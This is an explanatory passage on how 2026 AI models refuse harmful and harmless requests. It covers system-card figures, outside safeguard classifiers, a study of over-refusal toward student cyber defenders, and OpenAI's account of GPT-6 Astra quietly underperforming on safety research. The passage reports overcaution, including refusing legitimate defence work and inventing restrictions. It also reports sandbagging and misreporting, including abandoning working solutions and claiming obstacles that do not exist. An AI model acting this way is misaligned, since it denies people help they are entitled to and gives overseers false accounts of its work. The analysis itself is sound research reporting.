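In Anthropic's 2026 cards, the changes in refusals and harmful answers differed from model to model. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. In July, it reported that Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude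 models.

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 fit the familiar trade-off between safety and helpfulness, in opposite directions, and Opus 5 shows that a model can do well on both. But the models differ in size and training, and a result like Sonnet 5's could come from a higher safety weight, a larger number of harmful prompts in training, or a stricter grader.

Small differences in these rates can matter when the rates are close to 100%. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model a harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that violate Anthropic's rules, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore gave harmful responses to about 2.2% of these requests, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%.

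Developers also adjust refusals late in development in response to test results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it changed both models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. In the quoted statement, OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this by changing a reward, the training examples or something else.

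#### Refusals that come from outside the model

Some refusals come from safeguards outside the trained model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Separate classifiers block certain requests to Fable, and an older model answers them instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing these classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Someone who compared only the two products' refusals could easily mistake the difference for an effect of training.

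The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on what people ask. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that the first version of Fable's safeguards was deliberately cautious and activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers found much higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, and the testing company Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent because most users rarely ask about biology or cybersecurity.

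In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes handed a task to the older Opus 4.8 partway through, and the switch appeared in a separate log instead of in the response. A tester who read only the responses would have graded a mixture of two models without knowing it. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis, another tester, published only the first kind.

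The system prompt also affects how a model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled these requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when developers used the model without a system prompt. To measure the effect of reward training, testers would need access to the model without these layers, and preferably to a version from before the training.

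### Refusals in cyber defence

The benchmarks described earlier use prompts that researchers or language models wrote for testing. Campbell studied requests from people who needed the answers. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), the data company Scale analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from the defenders. Models refused 12.2% of them outright, or about 290, and gave other answers too vague to use. The rate varied widely by task:

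| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them. This resembles the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues found with XSTest, though here a refusal could leave a defender without help during an attack. The two groups contained different requests, so part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. Log analysis, for example, uses few of these words, but it is also less useful to an attacker than a method for disabling a security tool.

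Models refused requests more often when they mentioned permission. When Campbell removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell attributes this to the models treating a claim of authorization as a sign that the task is dangerous. Models could reasonably ignore such claims, since they can't check them and attackers can make them too, but refusing more often because of them is harder to defend.

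The study shows that over-refusal affects legitimate work, and that the refusal rate for one important task was more than three times the 12.2% average. None of the requests came from attackers, so the study doesn't show how the same models would have treated them. It also can't show why the models refused. The cause could be a reward grader that reacts to alarming words, training that had the models imitate too many refusals, or a filter outside the model. Campbell's post doesn't name the models, so readers can't compare the results with what the developers have said about training them.

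### Poor work without a refusal

Refusal rates also do not count cases where a model appears to accept a task and then does it badly. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done this on some safety research. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. To test this, they gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in details such as variable names and comments, which made the same code appear to belong to either safety research or research on improving capabilities. In the main result, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

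Open refusals explain little of that gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026) that the gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded these refusals. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a deliberate strategy, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

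The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the cause. In some tests, one of the graders gave higher scores for covertly doing less than for openly refusing or completing the task. IT之家 also describes a dataset of imitation examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting that dataset's effect from the finished model's parameters closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible. None of this evidence concerns the weights on safety and helpfulness, so it doesn't show an effect of reward weighting.

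Tests like those described so far, in which a judge looks for refusals, would count most of Astra's incomplete work as compliance. A model could therefore appear to over-refuse less while giving less help. OpenAI detected the difference because it graded how much of each task the model completed and compared matched versions of the same work.
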